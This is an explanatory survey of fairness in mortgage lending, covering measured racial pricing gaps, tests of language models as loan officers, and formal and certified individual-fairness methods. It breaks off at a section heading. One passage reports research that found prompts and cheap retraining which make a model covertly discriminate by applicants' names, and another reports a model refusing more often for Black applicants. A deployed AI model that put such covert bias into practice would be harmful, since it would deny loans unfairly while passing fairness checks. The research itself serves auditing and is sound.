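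*Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argues that borrowers' choices explain only part of the racial gap, because lenders also offered them different combinations of interest rates and points. Popick counted interest, points, lender credits and fees, and still found that Black borrowers paid more than similar white borrowers. Over 30 years, the difference in present value on a $200,000 loan was $1,583 for loans not insured by the government and $542 for FHA loans. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* puts the difference in cost at nearly zero. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019, which adds $1 or $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan.

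The price gap is probably small for most borrowers, though even a small overcharge adds up across millions of loans. The price gap is also harder to excuse than a refusal gap if, as Bartlett and colleagues argue, the lender doesn't bear the risk of default. For one applicant, a wrongful refusal usually does far more harm than paying an extra 2 basis points.

Moving the process online has not removed the gaps. Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders (fintechs) and other lenders had similar racial gaps in rates on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. On FHA loans, fintechs had smaller gaps than other lenders in 2009–2015, and in 2018–2019 for refinancing. Bhutta and colleagues found at least as many unexplained refusals at fintechs as at other lenders, though fintechs should have fewer if biased loan officers caused them. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated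 underwriting with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* compares fintechs, banks, credit unions and other lenders from 2018 to 2023, and reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently got worse terms than white borrowers.

### Language models as loan officers

Unlike a conventional credit model, a large language model learns from a vast body of text that includes people's prejudices, and anything in the applicant's file, including their name, can affect its output.

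In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran a paired test on large language models. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

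The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white applicants, and its suggested rates were 35 basis points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much. The gap was larger for weaker applications. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points, and the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over the life of an average loan. The model's earlier response to a question about whether it would discriminate was that it did not take personal characteristics into account. Bowen and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women.

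The researchers repeated the test on seven other models available in April 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight models suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Approval recommendations varied more, partly because the Llama models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts that said the applicant was Black, but nearly all of those about white applicants. Its refusals may have been a way to avoid discrimination, but they still meant that Black applicants were treated differently.

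A real lender would not tell the model an applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced stated race with typically Black or white names, the gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's answers fell to 1.3 points for approval and 10 basis points for interest rates. When they instead used cities with a high or low share of Black residents, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was no longer statistically significant.

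They then added a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in making the decision, while still stating the applicant's race. The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws worked less well, closing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Cook and Kazinnik (2024, revised June 2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are less optimistic about such instructions. In July 2024, they tested five models that lenders can download and run on their own computers, using 197 realistic applicant profiles. A simple prompt gave the model only the applicant's credit score and race, and an expanded prompt added income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Another version replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university,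 or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black. The table shows the average extra interest, in basis points, for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate.

| Model | Simple prompt, race | Expanded prompt, race | Expanded prompt, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

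With the simple prompt, Command R charged white applicants almost one percentage point more. Adding financial details reversed that gap and shrank some of the others, but it more than doubled the gap for the larger Llama model. A test with one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will behave with another. The university results are also hard to interpret because almost all Brigham Young students are Latter-day Saints, and the models may have been reacting to religion.

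An average can also hide how much the label affects a few applicants. With the expanded prompt, the larger Llama model gave the same rate to both versions of 163 profiles. The average gap of 32 basis points came entirely from the other 34 profiles, where the Black applicant's rate was about 1.9 percentage points higher on average.

Cook and Kazinnik worry that instructing a model to avoid bias may only mask the bias. They instead adjusted the model's internal calculations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the gap by a third on average and by up to 70%. Bowen and colleagues achieved a similar reduction with a one-sentence instruction, although they tested it on a different model.

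### Equal approvals, unequal internals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested whether a model can still carry a racial bias when its decisions look fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name, and gave them to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. A test this large would probably have detected a gap as big as the 1.3 points that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also showed no gap.

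Although the approval rates were equal, the applicant's name changed the decision in 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the applicant with the white name in 12 of them and only the applicant with the Black name in the other 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the model. Gemma processes text in 48 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. They subtracted the numbers for each white-name application from those for its Black-name twin and averaged the differences. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one, as if the model built up a racial signal and then suppressed it.

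To test whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers took 32 white-name applications that Gemma had approved and added a multiple of the average difference to the model's internal numbers. Adding a large enough multiple in the middle layers turned nearly all of the approvals into refusals. Making the opposite change for refused Black-name applications produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, decisions about Black-name applicants changed more easily than those about white-name applicants.

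This experiment shows what the model can be made to do, which is different from what it does with a real application. The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's own numbers, and Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40. They also tried differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions, but this may be partly because those differences were much smaller to begin with.

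Their other tests are closer to what could go wrong at a lender. They had a second model write new instructions for Gemma to lower approvals for Black names without asking for racial discrimination. They ran this search four times and tested the most effective prompt from each run on 500 new pairs. With the most harmful prompt, which was to favour applicants who resembled successful past borrowers, including in their names, Gemma approved 37.6% of white-name applicants and 10.0% of Black-name applicants. The prompt from the least successful run produced a gap of only about 2 points. Retraining Gemma on 500 pairs also made it discriminate, and this changed a tiny fraction of its parameters and cost less than a dollar. A lender that passes a paired test would therefore need to repeat it whenever someone rewrites the prompt or retrains the model.

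### What lenders use in 2026

None of these experiments shows that a real applicant lost a loan because of a language model. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for underwriting. *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, a National Mortgage News article on the first version of their study, said lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about granting mortgages. Cook and Kazinnik call their set-up a worst case. According to Tripathy and Buckmann, language models were still not standard as standalone credit models as of May 2026, and usually predicted less well than established methods from ordinary tables of financial data. They may be more useful for extracting facts from documents for a conventional model to use, though any bias in the extraction would carry over into the final decision.

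*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) reports that mortgage firms now use language models to help loan officers check applications, but doesn't say how many firms do so. Its test uses questions that loan officers had asked a working assistant, such as whether the deposits in a bank statement match the applicant's stated employer.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, they added a deposit to an applicant's bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models flagged the deposit 15.7% of the time when the sender had an English name and 74.0% of the time when the name was in another language. They flagged it 92.4% of the time for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the same names were written in Latin letters. When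 the researchers had the models rate their confidence and kept only the answers with the highest ratings, the gap between English and other names fell from 58 percentage points to 33.

The question was only which deposits *could* be foreign, and the name was the sender's, not the applicant's. A flag may lead a loan officer to ask for more documents, but it does not itself refuse the loan. Bhutta and colleagues found that when lenders refused minority applicants more often than recorded risk could explain, the lenders often cited an incomplete application or a problem verifying information, especially for Asian and Hispanic applicants. An assistant that flags more of these applicants' deposits could add to such refusals even if the model that makes the credit decision never sees a name.

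## What does it mean to treat similar applicants alike?

Individual fairness extends the paired test to any two applicants who are similar for the purpose of the loan decision, whatever groups they belong to. A woman who was refused a loan could then complain that the lender approved someone whose file was almost the same as hers. To judge her complaint, someone has to decide how similar the two files are and how far apart the decisions may be.

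Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the definition that most later work uses. It starts from a similarity metric, a rule that assigns a distance d(x, y) to any two applicants x and y. The distance is 0 if they are the same in every way that matters and close to 1 if they are very different. The lender's model M gives each applicant a probability of each outcome. The model is individually fair if, for every pair,

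D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the distance between the two applicants' probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz condition.

Comparing applicants by the difference between their chances can be too lenient when an outcome is rare, since chances of 1% and 11% are only 0.1 apart. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a measure based on ratios may work better. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 must then have chances within a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, for both approval and refusal. If one has a 1% chance, the other can have at most about a 1.1% chance.

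A lender can always meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance of approval. Dwork and colleagues therefore let it choose the most profitable rule that meets the condition, which can be found by linear programming. Suppose a lender gains 1 by approving a reliable applicant and loses 5 by approving a risky one, and the two are 0.3 apart. The lender would otherwise approve the first and refuse the second, but the condition lets their chances differ by at most 30 percentage points. The best rule then gives the reliable applicant a 30% chance and the risky one none. Much of the burden falls on the reliable applicant, who will probably be refused because she resembles the risky one.

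### Why a cut-off breaks the condition

The toy scorecard has a cut-off of 0.25, so an applicant who scores 0.24 has an approval chance of 0, and one who scores 0.26 has a chance of 1. If the metric is the difference in scores, the two applicants are 0.02 apart, but their approval chances differ by 1.

Moving the cut-off only changes which similar applicants get different decisions. If applicants are lined up from a clear refusal to a clear approval, each at a distance of less than 1 from the next, then somewhere a refused applicant stands next to an approved one, and that pair breaks the condition.

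The lender could solve this with a lottery in which the chance of approval is the score plus 0.25, rising from 0% at a score of −0.25 to 100% at 0.75. The two applicants would then have chances of 49% and 51%. But the guarantee covers only the chances, according to lecture slides from Duke University. Two people with identical files can still get opposite decisions, and the one who is rejected may not find that fairer than a cut-off.

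Many researchers apply the condition to risk scores instead of decisions. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that applying a cut-off to a fair score does not necessarily produce fair decisions. The condition is easier to meet for interest rates, because they can rise gradually with risk, without a lottery. In the earlier break-even formula, raising the chance of default from 12% to 13% raises the interest rate from 18.2% to 19.5%.

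*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid even a minimum driving age. That seems to count against the rule at least as much as against the age limit. A cut-off is predictable and easy to check, and the rule does not take either advantage into account.

### From changing one entry to changing a life

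The narrowest form of individual fairness is the attribute-flip condition, which requires that changing only the protected attribute leaves the decision unchanged. A lender can meet it by deleting the attribute, as with the toy scorecard. The earlier model that used postcode in place of group membership would therefore meet the condition for every applicant.

*On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) measures how far each person's predicted probability moves when only the protected attributes change. Across 14 datasets, the models tended to be most accurate for the people whose predictions moved least. On the German Credit dataset, the models did not use the protected attributes in any of ten rounds of testing, so changing them could not move any applicant's prediction. The dataset's 1,000 loans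 may be too few to reveal a weak link between those attributes and credit risk.

A somewhat broader version also allows small differences in the other inputs. The lender must then treat an applicant like anyone in the other group with, for example, an income within 0.1 of hers. This is closer to the complaints people make, because two applicants rarely match exactly. The general metric is broader still, since it covers every pair of applicants and can weigh any mixture of inputs.

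Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the applicant with herself as she would have been if her race had been different, rather than with someone else. Her income might then have been different too, along with anything else in her file that race had affected.

To work this out, an analyst needs a causal model of how race, income and the other entries affect one another. The analyst first uses the applicant's real file to infer the unrecorded facts about her, such as how hard she works. Then the analyst changes her race in the model, keeps those facts fixed, recalculates the file, and runs the lender's decision on the result. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, express the condition in this form:

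P(Y would be y if A were 1 | x, a) = P(Y would be y if A were 0 | x, a)

Y is the decision, and x and a are the applicant's actual file and group. The equation must hold for every possible decision y. It uses the file x only as evidence about who the applicant is, so the entries in the file may change when A changes.

The versions can lead to different decisions about the same person. Without its race term, the toy scorecard gives a minority applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 a score of 0.2, and she is refused. If discrimination at work has lowered her income by 0.3, a second lender could correct for this by adding 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to every minority applicant's score. She would then score 0.38 and get the loan.

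| Condition | First lender: race deleted | Second lender: 0.18 added |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Met: she is refused in either group | Broken: as a majority applicant she would score 0.2 |
| Flip, with income up to 0.1 different | Broken: a majority applicant with income 1.1 scores 0.26 | Broken: a majority applicant with income 1 scores 0.2 |
| General metric (distance = difference in score before any correction) | Broken: the applicant who scores 0.26 is only 0.06 away | Broken: a majority applicant with the same finances is refused |
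| Counterfactual fairness | Broken: with income 1.3 she would score 0.38 | Met: she scores 0.38 in either group |

If the first lender used the lottery instead of a cut-off, it would meet the general metric. She would have a 45% chance of getting the loan, compared with 51% for the majority applicant with an income of 1.1. The lender would still violate counterfactual fairness, because her chance would have been 63% with an income of 1.3.

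Counterfactual fairness takes in more of a person's life than the other conditions, but a lender can meet it and still break one of them. The second lender meets it only by using race, which US law forbids and which breaks the attribute-flip condition. Similarly, Fleisher objects to the attribute-flip condition because it rules out any correction for past disadvantage.

The verdict also depends on the value 0.3, which no credit file contains. Different causal models can fit the same data equally well and give different answers, so Rho and colleagues calculate a range. Their method finds the causal diagrams that are compatible with the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, and draws many possible values for the unseen factors under each remaining diagram. It then reports an interval that covers most of the results.

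They applied the method to the COMPAS data and separated three ways race can be linked to a score. A direct effect arises if the formula depends on race itself. An indirect effect runs through something race has affected, such as a criminal record that is longer because judges were stricter. The third link, which they call spurious, comes from a shared cause, such as a birthplace related to both a person's race and their score.

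They found that being African American was linked to higher scores through shared causes, while being older directly lowered the score. The result for age is consistent with the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted to the Broward scores. A link through shared causes is called "spurious", but it can still harm a defendant. If his score is higher because of where he was born, he is still judged by that score, even if changing his race alone would not have lowered it.

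### When equal approval rates split equal applicants

None of these conditions requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and the lender sorts them into three bands.

| Score band | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 20 | 50 |

If the lender approves only the high band, it approves 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. It can equalise the approval rates at 50% by also approving the middle band in Group B. But then it refuses 30 people in Group A with middle scores and approves 20 people in Group B with the same scores. That makes 600 pairs of applicants with equal scores and opposite decisions.

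A lottery does not remove the conflict here. Suppose applicants in the high, middle and low bands have chances h, m and l of being approved, whichever group they belong to. The difference between the groups' approval rates is then 0.2(h − l) + 0.1(m − l). If a better score never reduces anyone's chance, the difference is zero only when h, m and l are equal, so the lender would have to ignore the scores.

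Dwork and colleagues proved that, as long as no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair lender could produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. To calculate this distance, we treat each group as a pile of earth spread over the bands and move Group A's earth until its pile has the same shape as Group B's. For each move, we multiply the share of people moved by the distance they move, then add up the results. The earthmover distance is the smallest possible total.

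In the example, 20% of Group A has to move from high to low and 10% from middle to low. If neighbouring bands are 0.1 apart, the average distance moved across the group is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the approval rates cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points. If neighbouring bands are 0.5 apart, the limit is 25 points. Individual fairness therefore implies nearly equal approval rates only when the metric puts the two groups close together. In the first case, however, the lender can barely distinguish applicants with high scores from those with low scores, because their chances of approval may differ by at most 20 points.

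When two groups have very different credit scores, a lender can use the difference to discriminate. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up 10% of the population and most of its members have low scores. Out of 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others are in the low-score group. A hostile lender could show everyone in that group an advertisement designed to drive them away. The lender would lose 90% of its minority customers and 10% of the rest, while treating people with similar scores exactly alike.

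For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires equal approval rates between groups and applies the similarity condition only within each group. The method matches minority applicants to majority applicants who are as close to them as possible overall, then treats the minority applicants like their matches. This prevents a lender from filling a quota with badly chosen minority applicants, but some people with similar files still get different chances because they belong to different groups.

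### Who decides how similar two people are?

Everything so far depends on the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledged that finding a suitable metric was among the hardest parts of their approach and that society would probably have to settle for its best approximation.

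The lender is a poor choice to set the metric, because it could pick one that every possible model satisfies. Räz shows that this happens if the file is detailed enough to tell everyone apart and the metric puts any two different people at a distance of 1. Even the toy scorecard with its race term would then count as individually fair. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at a distance of 0 would force the lender to treat all applicants the same.

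Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores as a possible metric for loans. Blattner and Nelson found that scores are noisier for people with thin credit files, so two equally reliable people can have quite different scores. A metric based on those scores would count them as dissimilar, and so permit the difference in treatment it was supposed to detect.

A panel of experts could judge how similar applicants are. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs, so the experts could compare only a sample, and a model would have to estimate the rest. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method based on a sample can guarantee that similar applicants are treated alike in every pair. A weaker guarantee may be possible.

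Fleisher worries instead that experts may share a bias. Averaging many judgments removes random errors, but it wouldn't remove that bias. If 100 experts each place a minority applicant about 0.2 too far from her majority counterpart, the average will also be about 0.2 too far. He writes that researchers who learn metrics from human judgments had considered disagreement and difficult questions, but not implicit bias. He recommends checking the results against group measures, which can reveal a bias that can't be seen in single comparisons.

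Machine learning could instead be used to identify the inputs that best predict default, and similarity could be measured by those inputs. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this uses one predictive model to judge the fairness of another. Someone would then have to check that the first model was fair, and checking it with the same fairness condition would require another metric. Equally accurate models may also rely on different inputs and so produce different metrics. Dwork and colleagues had suggested that people might help choose the metric applied to them, but Eva notes that someone who underestimates racism might choose a metric that hides it.

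The law could settle part of the question. The US ban on using race in loan decisions already excludes some metrics, but it does not establish how much extra income makes up for a larger debt. A regulator would have to set that amount or approve one set by someone else.

Eva concludes that we should compare groups, using base rate tracking or a weaker form of it that only stops average scores from differing by more than base rates do. This avoids having to measure how similar individuals are. But if a lender swaps the scores of a reliable woman and an unreliable one, the average for women stays the same. Eva replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would detect the problem if many scores were swapped. They would not detect a single swap, even though one is enough for the reliable woman to lose her loan.

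### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly cannot be the definition of fairness, even with an agreed measure of similarity. A lender that refuses everyone meets this condition, as does one that adds the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score. A defender of the definition could reply that such a lender is behaving badly but not unfairly. Fleisher answers that if a refused applicant called the lender unfair, no one would think she was misusing the word.

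Räz adds that refusing everyone is expensive and isn't necessarily discrimination, and he looks for subtler cases. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.4 or more, with high scores meaning low risk, and then lowers every score by 0.1 without moving the cut-off. The distances between applicants' scores stay the same, so the scores still meet the condition. But if 40 of 100 minority applicants and 10 of 100 others originally scored at least 0.4 but below 0.5, minority applicants lose four times as many loans as the others. Räz acknowledges that this works only for certain distributions and only if the lender controls both the scores and the cut-off, which most lenders do.

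Fleisher's deeper objection is that the definition is circular. He compares two imaginary universities that both use race in admissions. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. A metric can be constructed for each university under which it treats similar applicants alike, so deciding which metric is acceptable requires a prior judgment about fairness.

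One reply is that the metric is still useful for recording such judgments and applying them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, though accepting it means no longer claiming that the metric defines fairness. The metric may still be enough for a refused applicant, because she can hold the lender to a standard that someone else set before she applied.

His last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has done a lot of charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and scores 20 points higher, and the committee still can't choose. If being undecided means the two are equally far from an ideal student, Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the retake. But the higher score moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can be right.

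This objection is weaker in lending. A commercial lender mostly cares about repayment, so it can compare very different applicants by their chance of default. The objection could matter more for a public lender that also wants to support new businesses or poorer neighbourhoods.

### Does the conflict with group fairness disappear?

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness clash only when people combine them with different beliefs about why groups differ. He imagines a bank whose records show that men repay more often than women. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. It decides that neither fact should count against future applicants.

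The bank could then require equal approval rates, or it could keep individual fairness but adjust the metric so that a woman with some late payments counts as similar to a man with fewer. Under either policy, a man might complain that a less qualified woman got his loan. If the bank had instead decided that the gap reflected personal choices, it could use an unadjusted metric or a group measure such as calibration, neither of which would correct for the gap. Binns concludes that the real disagreement is about the cause of the gap.

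His argument applies to the two groups with three score bands. If unfair treatment has pushed everyone in Group B down one band, a middle score in Group B is equivalent to a high score in Group A, and a low score to a middle one. In that case, the lender that approved middle scores only in Group B was treating equivalent people alike, and the applicants in the 600 pairs that seemed to show unfairness were not similar.

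But the conflict disappears only if unfair treatment explains enough of the gap. If it explains only a small part, the right adjustment is smaller, and a lender that made approval rates exactly equal would still treat some applicants differently even though the adjusted metric counts them as similar. Binns accepts that decision-makers will find it hard to agree on how much of a gap is unjust, for both factual and political reasons. Even if everyone agrees on the cause, a US lender can't adjust an applicant's file by race. So although Binns has shown that the two principles are compatible, a lender may still be unable to satisfy both.

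He also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises from one person to another. Räz disagrees, because a detailed enough file would distinguish every applicant from every other. However, his argument relies on the metric under which every model satisfies the fairness condition. The lender could then treat each applicant as unique, but no applicant could use the condition to challenge her treatment.

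### Finding the person who was treated differently

When a lender breaks a similarity condition, people can inspect the evidence, which consists of two similar applicants and their different results. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that every failure of individual fairness, however it is defined, should yield a finite piece of evidence like this. But the pair does not show whether the lender was wrong to refuse one applicant or to approve the other.

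*Beyond Consistency* (Waller and colleagues, 2025) compares each person's decision with the average decision for that person's nearest neighbours. If a lender refuses a woman but approves eight of the ten applicants most like her, the difference is 0.8. If it approves only one of the ten, the difference is 0.1, and her refusal is probably not the unusual decision.

In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) extend the measure to risk scores and give closer neighbours more weight. Suppose a woman has a predicted default risk of 30%, and her three neighbours have risks of 10%, 10% and 20%, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Her neighbours' weighted average is 12%, so her score is 18 percentage points above it. Zhao and Ng add the average square of these differences to the quantity minimised in training, which discourages such outliers.

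They prove that if every pair of neighbours meets the similarity condition, no one can be far from the local average. But people can be close to the local average even when some pairs don't meet the condition. A woman with a risk of 15% and two equally weighted neighbours at 5% and 25% matches the average exactly, although she differs from each of them by 10 points. If a lender overstates the risk of everyone in a neighbourhood by the same amount, the measure doesn't detect the error.

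The result also depends on who else is in the data and on how close someone must be to count as a neighbour. An applicant with no neighbours is compared only with herself, so her difference is zero. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many such applicants there are. Otherwise, an applicant with an unusual file, whose risk the lender may find hardest to judge, would appear to have been treated with perfect consistency.

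## How can one decision be proved independent of race or sex?

A lender can find out whether race changed an applicant's decision by running its model on her file once for each possible race, changing nothing else. If every run gives the same answer, the lender has proved the attribute-flip condition for her file. She may want a stronger guarantee, because nobody competing for the loan will have exactly her income and debts. A local certificate also covers everyone whose file is close to hers. A few extra runs of the model can't establish a local certificate or a global one.

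The toy scorecard gives each applicant 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × A and approves scores of 0.25 or above. It treats these three applicants differently:

| Income | Debt | Score in majority | Score in minority | Decision | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Depends on A | None |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Approved either way | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Refused either way | 0.35 |

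The decision on the applicant with an income of 1.0 changes with A, so she has no certificate. The applicant with an income of 1.5 clears the cut-off by 0.75 if she is in the majority and by 0.45 if she is in the minority. Her certificate is the smaller margin, 0.45. The applicant with an average income falls short by 0.35 in the majority and by 0.65 in the minority, so her certificate is 0.35.

On a chart of income against debt, this scorecard's cut-off is a straight line. An applicant's margin equals her distance from that line because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The certificate of 0.45 therefore proves that the lender would approve anyone, in either group, within 0.45 of her on the chart. The nearest point on the line is an income of 1.23 and a debt of 0.61, where a minority applicant scores exactly 0.25.

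### Reducing fairness to robustness

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers therefore built tools that measure how far an input can move before the answer changes, a property they call robustness. A lender can use the same tools to certify a loan decision:

1. Fix the protected attribute at each possible value, which gives a separate model of the remaining inputs for each value.
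2. Check that all these models give the applicant the same decision.
3. For each model, find the distance from her file to the nearest file that would get a different decision. The smallest of these distances is her certificate.

To see why this works, take anyone whose file is closer to hers than that smallest distance. The model for that person's group treats the two files alike, and step 2 shows that it gives her file the decision she actually got. With two sexes and five racial categories, a lender would need ten models to cover every combination. If a tool can prove only that a distance is at least some number, the lender can use that number instead, which makes the certificate smaller but still valid. (FairProof, covered in a later section, lets an applicant check such a certificate herself.)

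The reduction works for one applicant at a time. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) explains why a lender can't get a global certificate by running a robustness tool on all applicants at once. The tool would then have to prove that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful model. A global method has to compare each applicant with her counterpart in the other group.

### Why neural networks are hard to check

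The scorecard has one straight boundary, but a neural network can have a very complicated one. In the common design, each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives a different formula for the score. Fifty neurons allow up to 2^50 patterns, more than a million billion, and the nearest file that gets a different decision from the applicant's may be scored by a different formula. In the worst case, the time an exact search takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

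A faster method passes a whole range of files through the network at once. Suppose a lender wants to check everyone whose income and debt are each within 0.2 of those of the applicant with income 1.5 and debt 0.25. Without A, their scores range from 0.42 to 0.98, and with A the highest possible score is 1.28. All these scores are above 0.25, so the lender would approve everyone in the range.

In a neural network, the tool repeats this calculation layer by layer, and the ranges can become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same income, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but a tool that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of −1 to 1. The method is still sound, because the true value is always inside the range, but it may fail to certify a decision that is fair.

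Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, use this method for local certificates, which prove that every person similar to a given applicant gets a predicted probability within a stated amount of hers. Their similarity metric allows for inputs that vary together, so the files similar to hers form a tilted ellipse around her own. They enclose the ellipse in a box and compute bounds on the network's output over that box. This takes about as long as running the network twice, so a lender could do it while making the decision.

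But a quick answer may be useless if the network was not trained with certification in mind. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. When they only left sex out of the inputs, the average bound on the difference between similar people's predictions was 0.999. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound rules out almost nothing, though the actual predictions may have differed much less. When the researchers included the bound in the quantity minimised during training, it fell to 0.076, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 77.1%.

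### Bounding the gap between any two similar applicants

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, prove a global version of the condition. For a chosen similarity limit ε, they calculate a number δ such that

|f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every possible pair with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε

Here f is the network's predicted probability and d is the similarity metric. This condition sets the same limit on the difference in predictions for every pair of people within ε of each other, whereas the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues sets a tighter limit the closer two people are.

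To find δ, Benussi and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each applicant, and treats both applicants' files as unknowns. Yes-or-no variables indicate which part of its curve each neuron is on. Where a neuron's function is curved, they enclose it between two chains of straight lines. With 32 points on each chain, the error is about 0.00001.

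A solver then looks for the pair with the largest difference in probability. It repeatedly splits the problem by fixing some of the yes-or-no variables, and discards any branch that can't contain a larger difference than the largest found so far. Throughout the search it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the largest possible difference, so the lender can stop early and use the upper limit as its certificate. This approach has become far more practical because solvers are faster. Vidal and Ferry report that the best ones are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better computers.

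Benussi and colleagues stopped the solver after three minutes. Most of their networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons. They also got useful bounds for networks with thousands of neurons, though these tended to be looser. Wicker and colleagues say global methods work only for networks with a few dozen neurons. This claim is more accurate for training a network than for checking one, because training requires running the solver again for every applicant in every round.

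The table shows their results on the two public credit files, with sex as the protected attribute. "Sex removed" means ordinary training without sex as an input. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy among good risks and the accuracy among bad risks, so approving everyone would score 50%.

| | Taiwan, sex removed | Taiwan, fair training | German, sex removed | German, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
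| Certified difference (δ) | 0.230 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 77.9% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.8% | 69.9% | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Training time | about 30 seconds | 6 to 12 hours | 6 seconds | 12 to 19 minutes |

A lender can use this global bound to certify one decision. For example, a lender might refuse applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. With a bound of 0.8 percentage points, the lender can certify the approval of an applicant at 14%, because no similar person can be above 14.8%. With a bound of 23 points, it can't certify any approval, because even an applicant at zero might be similar to someone at 23%. It can certify a refusal only if the applicant is above 38%.

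### Counting the possible applicants who pass

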